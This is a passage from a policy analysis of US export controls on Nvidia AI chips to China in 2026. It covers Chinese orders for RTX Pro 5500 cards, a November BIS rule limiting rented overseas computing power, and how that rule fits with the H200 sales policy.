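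These shares measure new computing power, not revenue, and leave out smuggled chips, rented chips and Nvidia's weaker products. The 7% figure therefore understates Nvidia's influence in China. Chinese developers also still had the Nvidia chips they had bought before the controls.

The large market share of Chinese chips also doesn't mean that buyers preferred them. Huawei sold everything it could make while Beijing limited its main competitor, and buyers still paid far above Nvidia's price to get H200s. James may be right that Nvidia has lost its old position for good, but the prices suggest this happened more because of government decisions than because customers had found something better.

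### The orders for three million weaker cards

In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with US export limits. It costs about $11,700, less than half the price of an H200 and about a quarter less than Huawei's 910C.

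If the orders are real, the three million cards would be twice the number of AI chips that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. The $35 billion would be more than Nvidia earned from all its Chinese customers in fiscal 2025, its best year there. The three companies seem to have responded to the H200 shortage partly by trying to buy a much larger number of weaker Nvidia cards.

The orders for these cards are some of the best evidence that supporters of the dependence argument have from 2026. The cards support CUDA, so each one a company buys gives it another reason to keep its software working with Nvidia's. The orders also suggest that Huawei has not yet persuaded China's largest internet companies to rely on it, even for work that doesn't need a chip as powerful as the H200.

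But the orders also weaken the case for selling the H200. If a weaker card can keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's software, the United States doesn't need to sell them a chip as good for training as the H200. Someone who accepts the dependence argument but worries about security could therefore prefer the RTX Pro 5500. The government would probably not get its 25% share of those sales, though, because the tariff covers only chips about as powerful as the H200 or AMD's MI325X.

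Like the orders for two million H200s, these orders may exceed what buyers need. Beijing could also restrict the cards, particularly if they began to replace Chinese chips in inference. It is more likely to restrict a cheap card than the H200, because it wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

### The November rule on overseas data centers

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips abroad, including the Blackwell chips they could not buy. Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips, had used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's products to build data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

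On November 16, BIS issued a rule that took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The requirement also applies when the computing power goes to companies with a Chinese parent, or to companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.

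BIS set the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million. Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips that a data center can make available to such companies before the rule applies.

| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | about 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 333 |
| B300 | 54,000 | about 222 |

BIS counts data centers that share work over a network as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting chips among them. The rule also covers chips whose use changes after export. An operator in Brazil that buys chips for local customers may need a license to rent them to Alibaba later.

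Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though qualifying American companies are exempt. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick had determined that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have TSMC make their chips. That could matter for Huawei, which had stockpiled millions of chip components made by TSMC.

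The November rule was a sharp change for existing data centers. In guidance on May 31, BIS (2026) had told legitimate operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using chips they already held. At the July hearing, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga criticized Kessler for letting Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. The rule gave data centers that already served such companies 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

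McGuire told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was "unprecedented" for the Treasury Department and the National Security Council to write a Commerce Department rule. He took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to act. His reading fits Bessent's public complaints, though he was interpreting the press release rather than reporting what had happened inside the administration.

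### How the rule fits with the H200 policy

In its press release, BIS (2026) justified the November rule as a way to bring controls on remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. Chinese companies need American permission to buy an advanced chip, so by this reasoning they should also need it to rent one. The release does not mention the H200 or explain how the rule relates to the licenses BIS had been granting.

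Selling H200s to China is compatible, up to a point, with stopping Chinese companies from renting newer chips. Renting gave them access to Blackwell chips, which the administration refused to sell them, without a license or a 25% payment. It also avoided the supervision that came with H200 sales, so the administration had good reason to stop it. Ending the rentals could make the H200 more valuable to Chinese companies and so give Washington more influence over them.

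The policies are harder to reconcile when it comes to how the chips would be used. According to Johnson, the November rule says that the restrictions will make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted the H200 largely for training, and Beijing was reportedly prepared to allow imports for that purpose. A single license for 75,000 H200s covered about 99 times the computing power threshold in the November rule.

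Crossing the threshold only means an exporter needs a license, so the rule doesn't ban what the January rule allows. Still, if letting Alibaba train a model on 1,000 H200s in Malaysia is dangerous, it is hard to see why letting it train one on 75,000 in China is safer. The best explanation may be that different officials wrote the two rules. The Commerce Department wanted to allow the sales, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wanted tighter controls.

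### Whether the January rule still stands

BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the January rule. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November rule includes formally rescinding most of the Biden administration's diffusion rule, but not ending the case-by-case review of H200 sales. The chip bills Congress was considering in early December would also leave that review in place.

In early December 2026, American companies could still apply to sell H200s to China, and BIS had not publicly revoked the approvals it had already given. But Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips. If it started again, buyers would still need Beijing's approval to bring the chips into mainland China.
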